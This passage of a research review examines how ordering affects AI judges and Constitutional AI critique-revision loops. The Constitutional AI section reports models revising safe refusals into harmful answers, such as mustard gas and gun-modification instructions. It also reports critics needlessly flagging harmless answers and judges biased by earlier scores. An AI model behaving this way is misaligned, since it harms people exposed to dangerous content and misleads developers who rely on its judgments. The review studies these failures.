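In a second experiment, judges scored several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, in one response, and the researchers changed the order of the criteria. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. In the most extreme case, the average score for one criterion varied by 0.8 points on the five-point scale depending on its place in the list.

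The order of the score descriptions could also change which answer scored highest. Xu and colleagues compared scores averaged over the ten orders with scores from the usual 1-to-5 order, on prompts with four candidate answers. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset, and on 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge. These figures probably overstate the effect of bias. A judge that sees the same order ten times gives nearly the same whole number each time, so candidates may often tie, and averaging over different orders can break those ties without correcting any bias.

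Neither telling the judge to ignore the order of the descriptions nor having it reason step by step changed the bias much. Including two worked examples, one from each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders cancels the bias, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Using three orders improved agreement with human ratings about 70% as much as using ten, though the improvement was clear mainly for judges with a strong bias.

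### Earlier scores in view

AI judges often work in pipelines where an answer has already been scored. The earlier score may stay in the prompt, for example when a judge decides whether a revised draft needs more revision. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a score affects the next judgment.

They used 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Another model wrote the texts to be "competent but not exceptional", and each text stayed the same throughout. Judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

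- The judge saw only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- The judge also read that the answer was a revision.
- The judge read that the answer was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had received before.

The earlier scores were random numbers from 0 to just under 4, so they carried no information about quality and always meant that the previous attempt had failed. The judges did not know that the scores were random. Eight models scored every text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperature settings, which control how much a model's output varies. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

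| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in scores was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Neither of the two increases in pass rate was significant. The effect didn't steadily increase or decrease with model size, since it was largest for the smallest Llama model and smallest for the middle one. It was also much weaker for code reviews (about 0.05 points on average) than for the other kinds of text (about 0.3).

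There were only 20 texts, so the number of calls makes the results look more precise than they are. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore based their margins of error on the texts instead of the calls. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to −1.14.

The experiment shows that the judges lowered their scores after seeing a reviewer's low score for an earlier attempt. This can be reasonable, because a low score is normally evidence that something is wrong, and these judges had no reason to doubt it. But a pipeline that collects a new score usually needs an independent one, which these judges didn't provide.

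The third condition added an attempt number as well as a score, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the score alone. It also can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next one, because every earlier score was a fail.

### A fixed penalty or a pull towards the number

In studies of anchoring, people who see a higher number give higher estimates. An AI judge might do the same, or it might lower its score by a fixed amount whenever it sees that an answer failed before.

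For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues then looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the first digit of its score. With no history, "5" had a probability of 93% and "4" had 7%. When the model saw any earlier score, "4" had a probability of almost 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. They call this a threshold-like response because seeing an earlier score mattered far more than what that score was.

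The evidence for this is thin. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models barely reacted to the history. On another text, a summary about relativity, GPT-4.1 instead showed ordinary anchoring, with its score rising by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the relativity summary to test two remedies with GPT-4.1. One was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision history. The other was an instruction to analyse the answer against each criterion before scoring it.

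| Prompt | Score with no history | Score with history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| With a warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

Neither remedy reduced the total effect, and reasoning made it worse. With the warning, GPT-4.1's score no longer rose with the earlier one, but it still marked the summary down by almost half a point whenever the history was included. If the researchers had checked only whether higher earlier scores led to higher new ones, they would have concluded that the warning worked. The test covers one model and one text, so it shows that these remedies can fail but gives little evidence of how often they do.

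The warning worked better on data from a real system. Kapetanovic and colleagues, who all work for the messaging company Infobip, used 441 marketing messages that a small model had classified as compliant, drifting from the rules, or prohibited. People had supplied the correct labels, and the small model was right about half the time.

GPT-4.1 first reviewed the 222 messages the small model had mislabeled. It labeled 48 correctly without seeing the old label and 25 when the old label was shown, so showing the label reduced corrections by 48%. These were difficult messages. Even without seeing the old label, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the small model 66% of the time, compared with 82% when the label was shown.

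The researchers then took 219 messages the small model had got right and attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without the history, it switched 17 (10.18%) to the wrong label it had been shown. Some labels might have changed on a second run anyway, but the total number matching the attached wrong label rose from 25 to 41, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the switches.

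With the warning, accuracy on these 219 messages was 74% whether or not the prompt included a wrong label, and GPT-4.1 switched seven correct labels instead of 17. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy still fell by about five points. On the messages the small model had mislabeled, the warning helped only partly, and GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer labels when the prompt included the old one. Removing the earlier score or label from the prompt is more reliable where the pipeline allows it.

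### Earlier items in the same batch

Two years earlier, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) had found a related effect in AI judges. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models rated batches of passages for relevance to a search topic. They gave later passages lower scores when the earlier ones were highly relevant than when they were not. This is known as threshold priming, because the early passages seem to change how good a passage must be to count as relevant. People show the same contrast effect after a run of high-quality documents.

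Earlier items and earlier scores therefore seem to have opposite effects on AI judges. A passage gets a lower score after a strong passage, but also after a low score. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different models and tasks, and because a model rating a batch has both the earlier passages and its own earlier scores in context. Judging each item in a separate request removes both influences.

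The order of words within a description can also affect an AI judge's choice. In 2025, researchers adapted a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, using 200 pairs of candidates. Both candidates in a pair were described with the same adjectives, but one description listed the good qualities first and the other listed the bad ones first. When ChatGPT was shown both candidates together, it favoured the one with the good qualities first, which is a primacy effect. When it rated them separately, it usually gave both the same score, but when the scores differed, it tended to favour the one with the bad qualities first, which is a recency effect.

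### From judgments to training data

When an AI judge labels training data and the order of the answers is unrelated to their content, a moderate position bias does little harm to the average, but a strong one removes most of the signal. Suppose a judge as biased as Claude Haiku 4.5 compares two answers with a quality gap of 1. If a coin toss decides the order, the judge picks the better answer 51% of the time, compared with 73% for an unbiased judge. A developer would need hundreds of times as many labels from the biased judge to learn as much about that pair.

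Keeping only the pairs where the judge prefers the same answer in both orders avoids this problem but removes most of the close comparisons. A preference model needs those comparisons to choose between several good answers from the same assistant.

Earlier scores can do more damage because they don't affect all answers equally. Suppose a judge scores a first draft at 3.9 and would score its revision at 4.2 without any history. If the prompt for the revision includes the draft's failing score and the judge takes off 0.4 points, the revision gets 3.8, and the preference pair marks the draft as better. Neither random ordering nor more labels can fix this, because only revisions are judged with a history and every revision gets the same kind of penalty.

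A second judge that sees the first judge's label is also a weaker check than it appears. In the Infobip data, seeing the old label made GPT-4.1 more likely to repeat the small model's mistakes. A developer who took agreement between the two models as a sign of reliability would have trusted the wrong labels more.

None of these studies of AI judges trained a model on the affected judgments, so they don't show how much of the bias would reach an assistant. Xu and colleagues point out that a reward model using their scores would be given a different winner on roughly a quarter of prompts. The closest evidence still comes from Kern and colleagues, who trained small classifiers, but on labels from people rather than AI judges.

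A direct test would have one judge label the same answer pairs in a fixed order, in random order, and in both orders with a correction. Researchers would then train several models on each set of labels to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between training runs. The labels would be cheap, and small models would be enough for a first result.

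## Critique and revision with the principles in a different order

In a critique-revision loop, unlike in the tests of AI judges, each critique after the first applies to a draft that has already been revised in response to earlier ones.

### The loop in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the loop at Anthropic as a way to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually went along with harmful requests. The loop works like this:

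1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of a request for a critique and a request for a revision.
3. The model criticises its answer as the first request asks.
4. The model rewrites the answer as the second request asks.
5. The rewrite replaces the old answer, and the process returns to step 2.

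Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision. The model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, so the researchers added worked examples to its instructions. The 182,831 prompts yielded about 731,000 revisions. The researchers then trained a fresh model on these revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. A second stage used AI comparisons and reinforcement learning.

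The paper's introduction describes training on the final revisions, but its methods section describes training on revisions from every round. If the methods section is right, only a quarter of the revisions came from the end of a chain, which would dilute any order effect on the last draft.

In one published chain of critiques and revisions, two principles conflict. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision is a refusal that suggests food banks. The third critique is that the answer should warn more strongly that theft is illegal, and the third revision opens with that warning. The fourth critique, which is about whether the answer suits young children, is that it should not talk about illegality. The final answer says only that stealing is wrong. If the third and fourth principles had been swapped, the final answer would probably have called theft illegal.

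Each draw was independent, so there were 65,536 possible sequences of four principles, and about a third of the prompts must have been given the same principle more than once. Random draws keep any one principle from always coming last, but a random order can still be worse on average than a well-chosen one.

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts with preference models trained on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision and helpfulness scores fell. They warn that high scores from these models are less reliable, and the people who provided the older labels probably rewarded evasive answers. When they read the drafts themselves, the first revision had removed most of the harm and later gains were harder to see.

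Bai and colleagues found that using more principles made no clear difference to harmlessness, though they expected it to make the answers more varied. Skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision gave worse results with small models but made little difference with large ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revision improved the answer. They did not compare different orders of the principles, and their result on the number of principles doesn't show whether order matters, because they drew the principles at random, which averages over the orders.

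### A direct test of order

Researchers at the University of Tsukuba and AIST, a Japanese national research institute, ran the missing comparison. In a Japanese conference paper, 三森, 高村 and 乾 (2026), in *Constitutional AI における原則適用順序と有害転化現象の分析*, sorted Anthropic's 16 principles into three levels of abstraction:

- Level 3 has six principles about harm in general, such as removing anything harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal.
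- Level 2 has seven principles that add examples of harm, such as racism and sexism.
- Level 1 has three principles about particular acts, such as theft and hacking, or about gender bias alone.

The researchers took 300 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered each prompt and revised its answer three times, and GPT-4o judged whether each draft was harmful. They compared six ways of choosing the principles and ran each five times with different random seeds, which gave 1,500 chains of revisions per method. The table shows the percentage of answers judged safe.

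| Choice of principles | First answer | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.6% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Abstract to specific (levels 3, 2, 1) | 74.1% | 89.0% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Specific to abstract (levels 1, 2, 3) | 72.7% | 86.3% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Level 1 only | 72.5% | 87.3% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Level 2 only | 72.7% | 85.4% | 89.1% | 91.9% |
| Level 3 only | 73.8% | 89.9% | 92.5% | 93.1% |

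Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of order, since both methods use one principle from each level. Going from abstract to specific produced 32 more safe answers out of 1,500, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. The researchers suggest that it helps to remove harm broadly first and make specific corrections later.

The evidence for this difference is modest. If all the answers were independent, the gap would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is unlikely but not extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers did not report a significance test for it.

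The abstract-to-specific chains also started about 1.5 points ahead by chance, since no principle had yet been applied. Three revisions would have removed about nine-tenths of that lead if the extra harmful answers in the other group were as easy to repair as the rest. But if those answers were unusually hard to repair, the lead could account for most of the final gap.

Order also had a much smaller effect than revision itself, which raised the safety rate by about 20 points under every method. Among the three single-level methods, the choice of level made a difference of 1.6 points, nearly as much as order did.

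### When a revision makes a safe answer harmful

Most of the gap between the two orders appeared in the last round. After two revisions, the abstract-to-specific chains were ahead by only seven safe answers. In the third round their lead grew by another 25, about 10 because they fixed harmful answers more often and 15 because they turned safe answers harmful less often.

三森 and colleagues call the spoiling of a safe answer *harmful conversion*. They define its rate as the share of answers judged safe at one step that GPT-4o judges harmful after the next revision. Adding up their counts for all six methods shows how the benefit of revising shrinks:

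| Revision | Harmful answers repaired | Safe answers spoiled | Harmful conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,410 | 109 | 1.7% |
| Second | 576 | 227 | 2.9% |
| Third | 398 | 252 | 3.1% |

By the third round, the model was making almost two safe answers harmful for every three harmful ones it made safe. Of the 628 answers that were harmful at the end, 252 (40%) had been safe one revision earlier.

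The conversion rate could rise after the first round even if every revision were equally risky for a given answer. By then, the safe answers include many that started out harmful, and revision may more easily make these harmful again because the model tends to obey their prompts.

One conversion began with a request for instructions to make mustard gas, which the model had refused. The program then drew a general principle against harmful and unethical content. The critique called the refusal dishonest and vague. It also objected that the refusal might lead the user to think making the gas was complicated or impossible, and the revised answer gave instructions.

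In another case, the model had refused to explain an illegal gun modification, and the next principle concerned misogyny. The critique found no misogyny but suggested improving some of the wording, and the revision then explained the modification.

The critique request in the mustard gas case asks for details on how the answer can improve. The misogyny principle asks for the strongest argument that something in the answer could be misogynistic. Both push the model to find fault with an answer that needs no change, so their wording may matter as much as how abstract they are. A poster about the experiment, Inui (2026), *nlp2026 Constitutional AI における原則適用順序と有害転化現象の分析*, reports that conversion is more likely when the principle doesn't match the harm in the prompt and when the critique goes beyond the principle.

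The researchers also found more conversions when abstract principles came late, and they recommend against ending with one. In the last round, the conversion rate was 2.1% for chains that went from abstract to specific and 3.2% for chains that went from specific to abstract. But the rate was highest, at 3.7%, for chains that used only specific principles (level 1), and it was 2.9% for chains that used only abstract ones (level 3). The last principle's level of abstraction therefore can't explain the pattern by itself. The earlier principles may matter too, or some of these differences may be due to chance, since each rate is based on 29 to 51 conversions.

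Across the runs, conversion and final safety had a correlation of −0.697, so runs with more conversions tended to end with fewer safe answers. This is partly true by definition, because an answer converted in the last round is harmful at the end. The level 1 chains were an exception. They had the most conversions in the last round but still finished with the second-highest safety rate, because they also repaired more harmful answers than any other method.

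The experiment covered one small model and one judge, GPT-4o. The judge followed HarmBench's instructions, which don't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a loop that turned every answer into an empty refusal would have scored perfectly. Llama also refused many requests from the start, whereas Anthropic's starting model usually complied, so Llama had more safe answers that revision could make worse. The researchers didn't train a model on the revisions, and a two-point difference in the text might shrink, persist or grow in a trained assistant.

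### Small models that criticise badly

The model also affects whether a critique-and-revision loop improves or worsens answers. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 HarmBench prompts. They first altered the models to suppress refusals, then had each one answer, criticise its answer and rewrite it once.

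The two models based on Llama became much less harmful after revision. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved less, mainly because their critiques often missed the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but added a warning and kept the dangerous content.

The alteration may have caused some of these failures. Qwen-2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgments fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, because it almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. It could still classify most harmful situations correctly in multiple-choice questions, but it didn't reliably use that knowledge when asked for an open-ended critique.

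The experiment can't show an order effect because each answer went through only one round. It suggests that the Tsukuba result may not carry over to other models, since Llama belongs to the family that revised most successfully here. Chacón Menke and Phan also found that their critique prompt needed the words "if necessary" when it recommended refusal. Without them, the models flagged and changed harmless answers. Similar wording might reduce harmful conversion by letting the critic leave a good answer alone.

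In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) trained a model of similar size, Llama 3 8B, using the whole Constitutional AI process. The success rate of attacks fell by 40.8%, but the model became less helpful. The final version also showed signs of model collapse, in which a model's output degrades after training on model-generated text. Zhang suspects that the small model's revisions weren't good enough to learn from.

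### Keeping the best draft instead of the last

A loop that always keeps the last draft gives the last principle unusual influence, because no later step can correct its mistakes. *Constitutional AIにおけるセーフティアラインメントの改善* (綿岡, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring every draft and keeping the best one.

They used a Japanese model with 3.6 billion parameters, small enough to make obvious mistakes. When a user asked for private information, the model declined in its first answer and first revision, but its second revision was just "(enter in text box)". Another question asked whether people from South America are untrustworthy. The model first answered that this was subjective and depended on personal beliefs, but by its second revision it answered that it didn't trust all Latin Americans.

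The researchers ran two rounds of revision on answers to 1,715 questions, which left three drafts of each answer, including the original. They scored each draft by the probability that a model would label it "harmless" minus the probability that the model would label it "harmful". They trained one copy of the small model on the last draft of each answer and another on the highest-scoring draft. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers to a separate list of risky questions.

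| Training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8% |
| Last drafts | 35.0% |
| Best drafts | 13.0% |

Choosing the best draft more than doubled the improvement. Unlike the Tsukuba experiment, this one shows an effect on a trained model. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere, because GPT-4 wrote the training questions to resemble those on the test list and because a larger model would presumably make fewer drafts worse. The test also didn't show whether the model became less useful for ordinary questions.

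Selection limits the damage from a bad last step, but it doesn't remove the effect of order, because each draft still depends on the ones before it and mistakes can build up over many rounds. If a perfect selector had chosen between each chain's last two drafts in the Tsukuba experiment, the final safety rate would have been 96.5% for abstract to specific and 95.3% for specific to abstract. The gap between the two orders would have been about half as large, and even the worse order would have had a higher safety rate than the better one had without selection (94.5%). A real selector would make mistakes, but for a developer who has the budget to score every draft, selection looks more promising than finding the ideal order.

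### All the principles at once

A developer can also avoid applying principles one at a time by giving the critic all the relevant ones together. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) does this with French criminal law. A model first sorts each prompt into one or more of five categories, such as fraud or discrimination. A second model answers the prompt, criticises its answer against all the legal articles for those categories, and revises it once.

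They compared this with four rounds of Constitutional AI on 1,000 adversarial prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

| Model | First answer | After four rounds of Constitutional AI | After one legal critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

The legal method also took less than half the time. But the two methods differed in much more than sequence. The legal method chose articles to match the prompt, while Constitutional AI drew principles at random, so a critique could easily address misogyny when the problem was fraud. The legal method's revision prompt also explicitly ruled out harmful content in fiction and included an instruction to show empathy. The test excluded prompts outside the five categories. To isolate the effect of sequence, the researchers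 would need to apply the same legal articles one at a time, with the same instructions, and compare the result with that of a single critique.

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the whole list of principles before it writes an answer. The model then scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and writes a critique and a revision only if at least one score is below 3.

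On a list of 12 deliberately unusual principles, such as avoiding a human-centred view, this critique and revision cut the rate of violations from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 47.3% to 13.3% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The models already had the list when they wrote their first answers, so the improvement came from the checking and revision.

They also compared Reflect with an adapted version of Self-Refine, a method that repeats feedback and rewriting. Self-Refine did better on the 12 principles, with 1.8% violations after one cycle and 1.4% after the full procedure, but it used about two to six times as much text. On a simpler list (be helpful, honest and harmless), GPT-4.1-mini violated the principles 0.27% of the time before any revision, 0.20% with Reflect, and 0.60% after one cycle of Self-Refine. This looks like harmful conversion, where a model spoils answers that were already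 good. But with 500 prompts scored on three principles, these rates would amount to only four, three and nine violations.

Bell and colleagues accept that Reflect can also introduce violations, partly because the model often flags answers that their judge considered acceptable. They also trained GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of the revised answers. Without any principles in its prompt, its average score on the 12 principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. Training with DPO on pairs of first and revised answers raised the score only to 1.70. The wording of a revision can have a large effect on a trained model, but the effect depends on the training method.

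A follow-up paper, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), trains models to do the checking themselves. Each training example contains 8 to 15 randomly chosen principles. The model drafts an answer, considers which principles it could follow better, and decides to KEEP or REVISE the draft. In a third of the examples used before reinforcement learning, the correct decision is KEEP. During reinforcement learning, a judge compares each revision with the model's draft, and the model loses reward if the revision is worse. It also loses reward if its first draft is worse than one from the original model, so it can't earn easy rewards by writing bad drafts and fixing them.

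This training directly penalises the mistake that causes harmful conversion. On principles that the five trained models had not seen, an AI judge preferred their answers in 67% to 87% of comparisons with models prompted to reflect. The researchers also report better results than with traditional Constitutional AI training, which they criticise for using one random principle at a time. But the new method also uses different rewards and shows the model the principles when it answers, so this comparison doesn't show how much the sequence matters.

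Even when a critic gets all the principles at once, the prompt has to list them in some order. Xu and colleagues found that the order of criteria in a rubric changed AI judges' scores in nearly all their tests. A critic given 12 principles might likewise focus more on the first or the last. Developers can easily check this by shuffling the list and comparing the revisions with those from repeated runs in one order.

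### What a list of principles leaves open

The critic would still have to decide what to do when principles conflict, even if the order of the list made no difference. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They had models write principles to explain people's choices between two answers in three public datasets, then applied the same principles in different ways.

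In one method, an AI judge saw the whole list of principles and chose the better answer. In the other, a model chose under each principle separately, and the majority vote decided. The two methods picked the same answer only 73% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. Some of the disagreement is random, since a single model applying the same principle twice gave the same verdict only about 81% of the time. Rewriting the principles more clearly raised agreement to 78%.

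The researchers also tried a strict ranking, in which the most accurate principle that applies alone decides the verdict. It agreed with the majority vote, which counts the principles equally, 83% of the time. The two rules matched people's choices about equally often (60.1% for the ranking and 60.7% for the majority vote), while the AI judge matched them 64.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues point out that the judge may do better by adding criteria of its own, in which case the written list doesn't fully explain its decisions.

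A critique-revision loop settles conflicts between principles by the order they happen to come in, because the last revision can undo earlier ones and no later step checks whether the answer still follows the earlier principles. In the grocery store example, the model dropped the warning that theft is illegal because the principle about children came last. If the model had applied all the principles at once, it would have had to choose between them, and another model might have chosen differently. With either method, a developer who wants a particular result has to specify which principle takes priority.

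## How early drafts shape later revisions

The order of principles can change a chain of revisions because every step starts from what earlier steps left behind. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, describe a revision loop with a formula that lists everything the next draft can depend on:

next draft ~ reviser(task, current draft, feedback, history)

The symbol ~ means that the reviser, a language model with fixed settings, samples the next draft at random. The history is whatever earlier drafts and feedback remain in the prompt. If two chains reach the same task, draft, feedback and history, they are equally likely to produce any given next draft, even if their earlier steps differed.

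Suppose a model answering the drain question wrongly assumes that the user has plastic pipes. The assumption may persist because later revisions edit the draft that contains it. A revision may also delete it, and the model may then reintroduce it because the old draft is still in the conversation. Or the critic, often the same model, may make the same assumption and fail to flag it. These problems need different remedies, so the most useful experiments change one input to the formula and hold the others fixed.

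### The same instruction, whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving word problems. In one problem about a boy making snowballs for a fight, the first piece was only the question of how long it would be before he was ready. Later pieces gave his target of 60, how many he makes per hour and how many melt. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

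Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it came in one. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93 to 46 out of 100. Models that got all the pieces at once, as a list, kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Models did worse with split instructions even though they often had several attempts, with the conversation ending as soon as they gave a correct answer.

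Laban and colleagues found that models tended to give a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with guesses, and then kept building on those guesses after the user supplied the real details. Models also adjusted their answers most to the first and last turns and neglected the middle ones, a mixture of primacy and recency.

When models received an instruction piece by piece, most of the loss in performance came from inconsistency. A model's good runs (the 90th percentile) scored 16% lower, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Removing as much randomness as possible from GPT-4o cut this gap from 18 points to 3 when the instruction came whole, but the gap was still about 30 points when it came in pieces. A slightly different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

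The researchers also tried restating all the pieces in one final message. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns | Pieces over several turns, then all restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Restating everything in one message after the conversation recovered about half of the loss. The model has every piece in a single message in both the second and last columns, and the main difference is that the last column also includes the old conversation. With that conversation included, GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. Repeating all the known pieces at every turn helped less, with scores of 61.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 65.3 for GPT-4o. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to gather their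 requirements into one message and start a new conversation, which the second column suggests recovers nearly all of the loss.

This experiment varied the pace of the information, not its order. The researchers dropped instructions for which shuffling the pieces within one message lowered performance by more than a fifth. The remaining instructions would suit a test of order, because any difference between two sequences of turns would come mainly from the conversation. But the simulated user chose each next piece to fit the conversation, so the experiment didn't make that comparison.

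In some tasks, early drafts don't make the final result worse. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they received it whole, since new sentences add to a translation without changing the rest.

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem has persisted. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) still found a loss, both with and without document lookup, and high scores on complete instructions didn't guarantee a small loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) largely closed the gap in five models by training each model to imitate its own behaviour on complete instructions and to hold back its answer in the early turns. The size of the recovery is uncertain because there were only about 100 test instructions per task.

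### Errors carried by the draft

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage a draft can carry by itself, without the earlier conversation. They had models edit real work documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and subtitles. Each edit took place in a new session, so errors could pass only through the document. The edits came in pairs that should cancel out. For example, a model splits a ledger into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back into date order. Any difference from the original ledger is an error.

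After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of a quarter of the content, and all 19 models together had corrupted an average of half. Most models handled Python code without loss. Early results predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20, GPT 5 had preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 64%.

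The damage slowed over time. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first two edits and 0.6 in the last two, perhaps because the later rounds repeated earlier edits. The researchers shuffled the edits but didn't compare one order with another, so the experiment shows that errors accumulate but not whether order matters.

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, also withheld the conversation history, but asked for improvements instead of reversible edits. Four models worked through 12 turns on scientific ideas, code and maths problems, with 50 tasks of each kind. After the first turn, a model saw only its previous output and a short instruction, which was either vague ("improve it") or specific, such as to make code faster or explain each step of a proof in more detail.

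When models revised code repeatedly, pass rates for the stronger models peaked on the first turn, at up to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4, and often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. With vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. But later prompts left out the original task, so the models could not check their code against it. Repeating the task in every prompt should give better results.

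In maths, the wording of the instruction made a large difference. On the last turn, Llama 3.1 8B had the right answer to 82% of the problems when told to elaborate on each step, but only 34% when told to "improve" the solution. The 82% is surprisingly high for a small model on hard competition problems. A Gemini model graded all 12 turns together and was given the correct answer, so the result needs an independent check. Like the document experiment, this one varied the number of rounds but not the order of different instructions.

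A bad draft is not always hard to repair if the feedback is good. Jiang and colleagues had a program check each draft against rules such as an exact word count and report every remaining violation, for up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test how much the first draft mattered, they had some of the weaker models and Llama 3.1 8B revise each other's drafts in 240 word-count tasks. Llama reached the target 76.2% of the time when it started from its own drafts.

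| Other model | Revising its own drafts | Revising Llama's drafts | Llama revising this model's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 15.8% | 17.1% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.4% | 33.8% | 81.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 8.3% | 12.9% | 85.4% |

Changing the draft's writer moved the success rate by 1 to 9 points, while changing the reviser moved it by 42 to 77 points. Some models barely act on exact feedback. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, typically left the word count unchanged when asked to remove up to 10 words or add up to 20. However, a false assumption that runs through the whole argument may be much harder to remove than a wrong word count, which is easy to fix in almost any draft.

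### Errors carried by the conversation

In the same experiment, 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of rule, produced at least one draft identical to an earlier one. Runs that had often repeated themselves by the fourth revision seldom recovered.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the conversation history was causing models to repeat themselves. They took runs in which the model was repeating itself and continued each one twice from the same draft and feedback, once with the earlier exchanges and once without. In word-count tasks, removing the history raised the chance that the model would stop repeating itself on its next try by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. But final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. With other models and rules, removing the history sometimes made repetition more likely, and it usually changed final success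 by between −1 and +6 points. A model that can't act on the feedback will usually fail without the history too.

The conversation history also has benefits. In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a revision can go wrong: the model spoils something correct, ignores the feedback, or applies it but makes new mistakes in the reasoning that follows. They measured all three on logic puzzles, where a program can check each cell of a grid. As conversations grew longer, models kept over 90% of their correct cells but applied less of the feedback, and eventually fixed fewer than 10% of the wrong cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned.

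The researchers then cut the prompt down to the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback. The models changed more correct cells to wrong ones, but Gemma and Llama also fixed more of the errors that the feedback hadn't mentioned. Choi and colleagues suspect that a long history makes the models copy more from earlier answers, which preserves both correct and incorrect cells.

The proposed remedy is to edit the model's answer directly. The user corrects the faulty sentence and deletes whatever depends on it, and the model continues from there. In the main tests, one model had the correct answer and wrote feedback without revealing it, and GPT-5-mini made the edits. An extra condition kept the old conversation and added the edited answer as a new message. The table shows the share of hard maths problems (MATH-hard) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA) solved after nine rounds.

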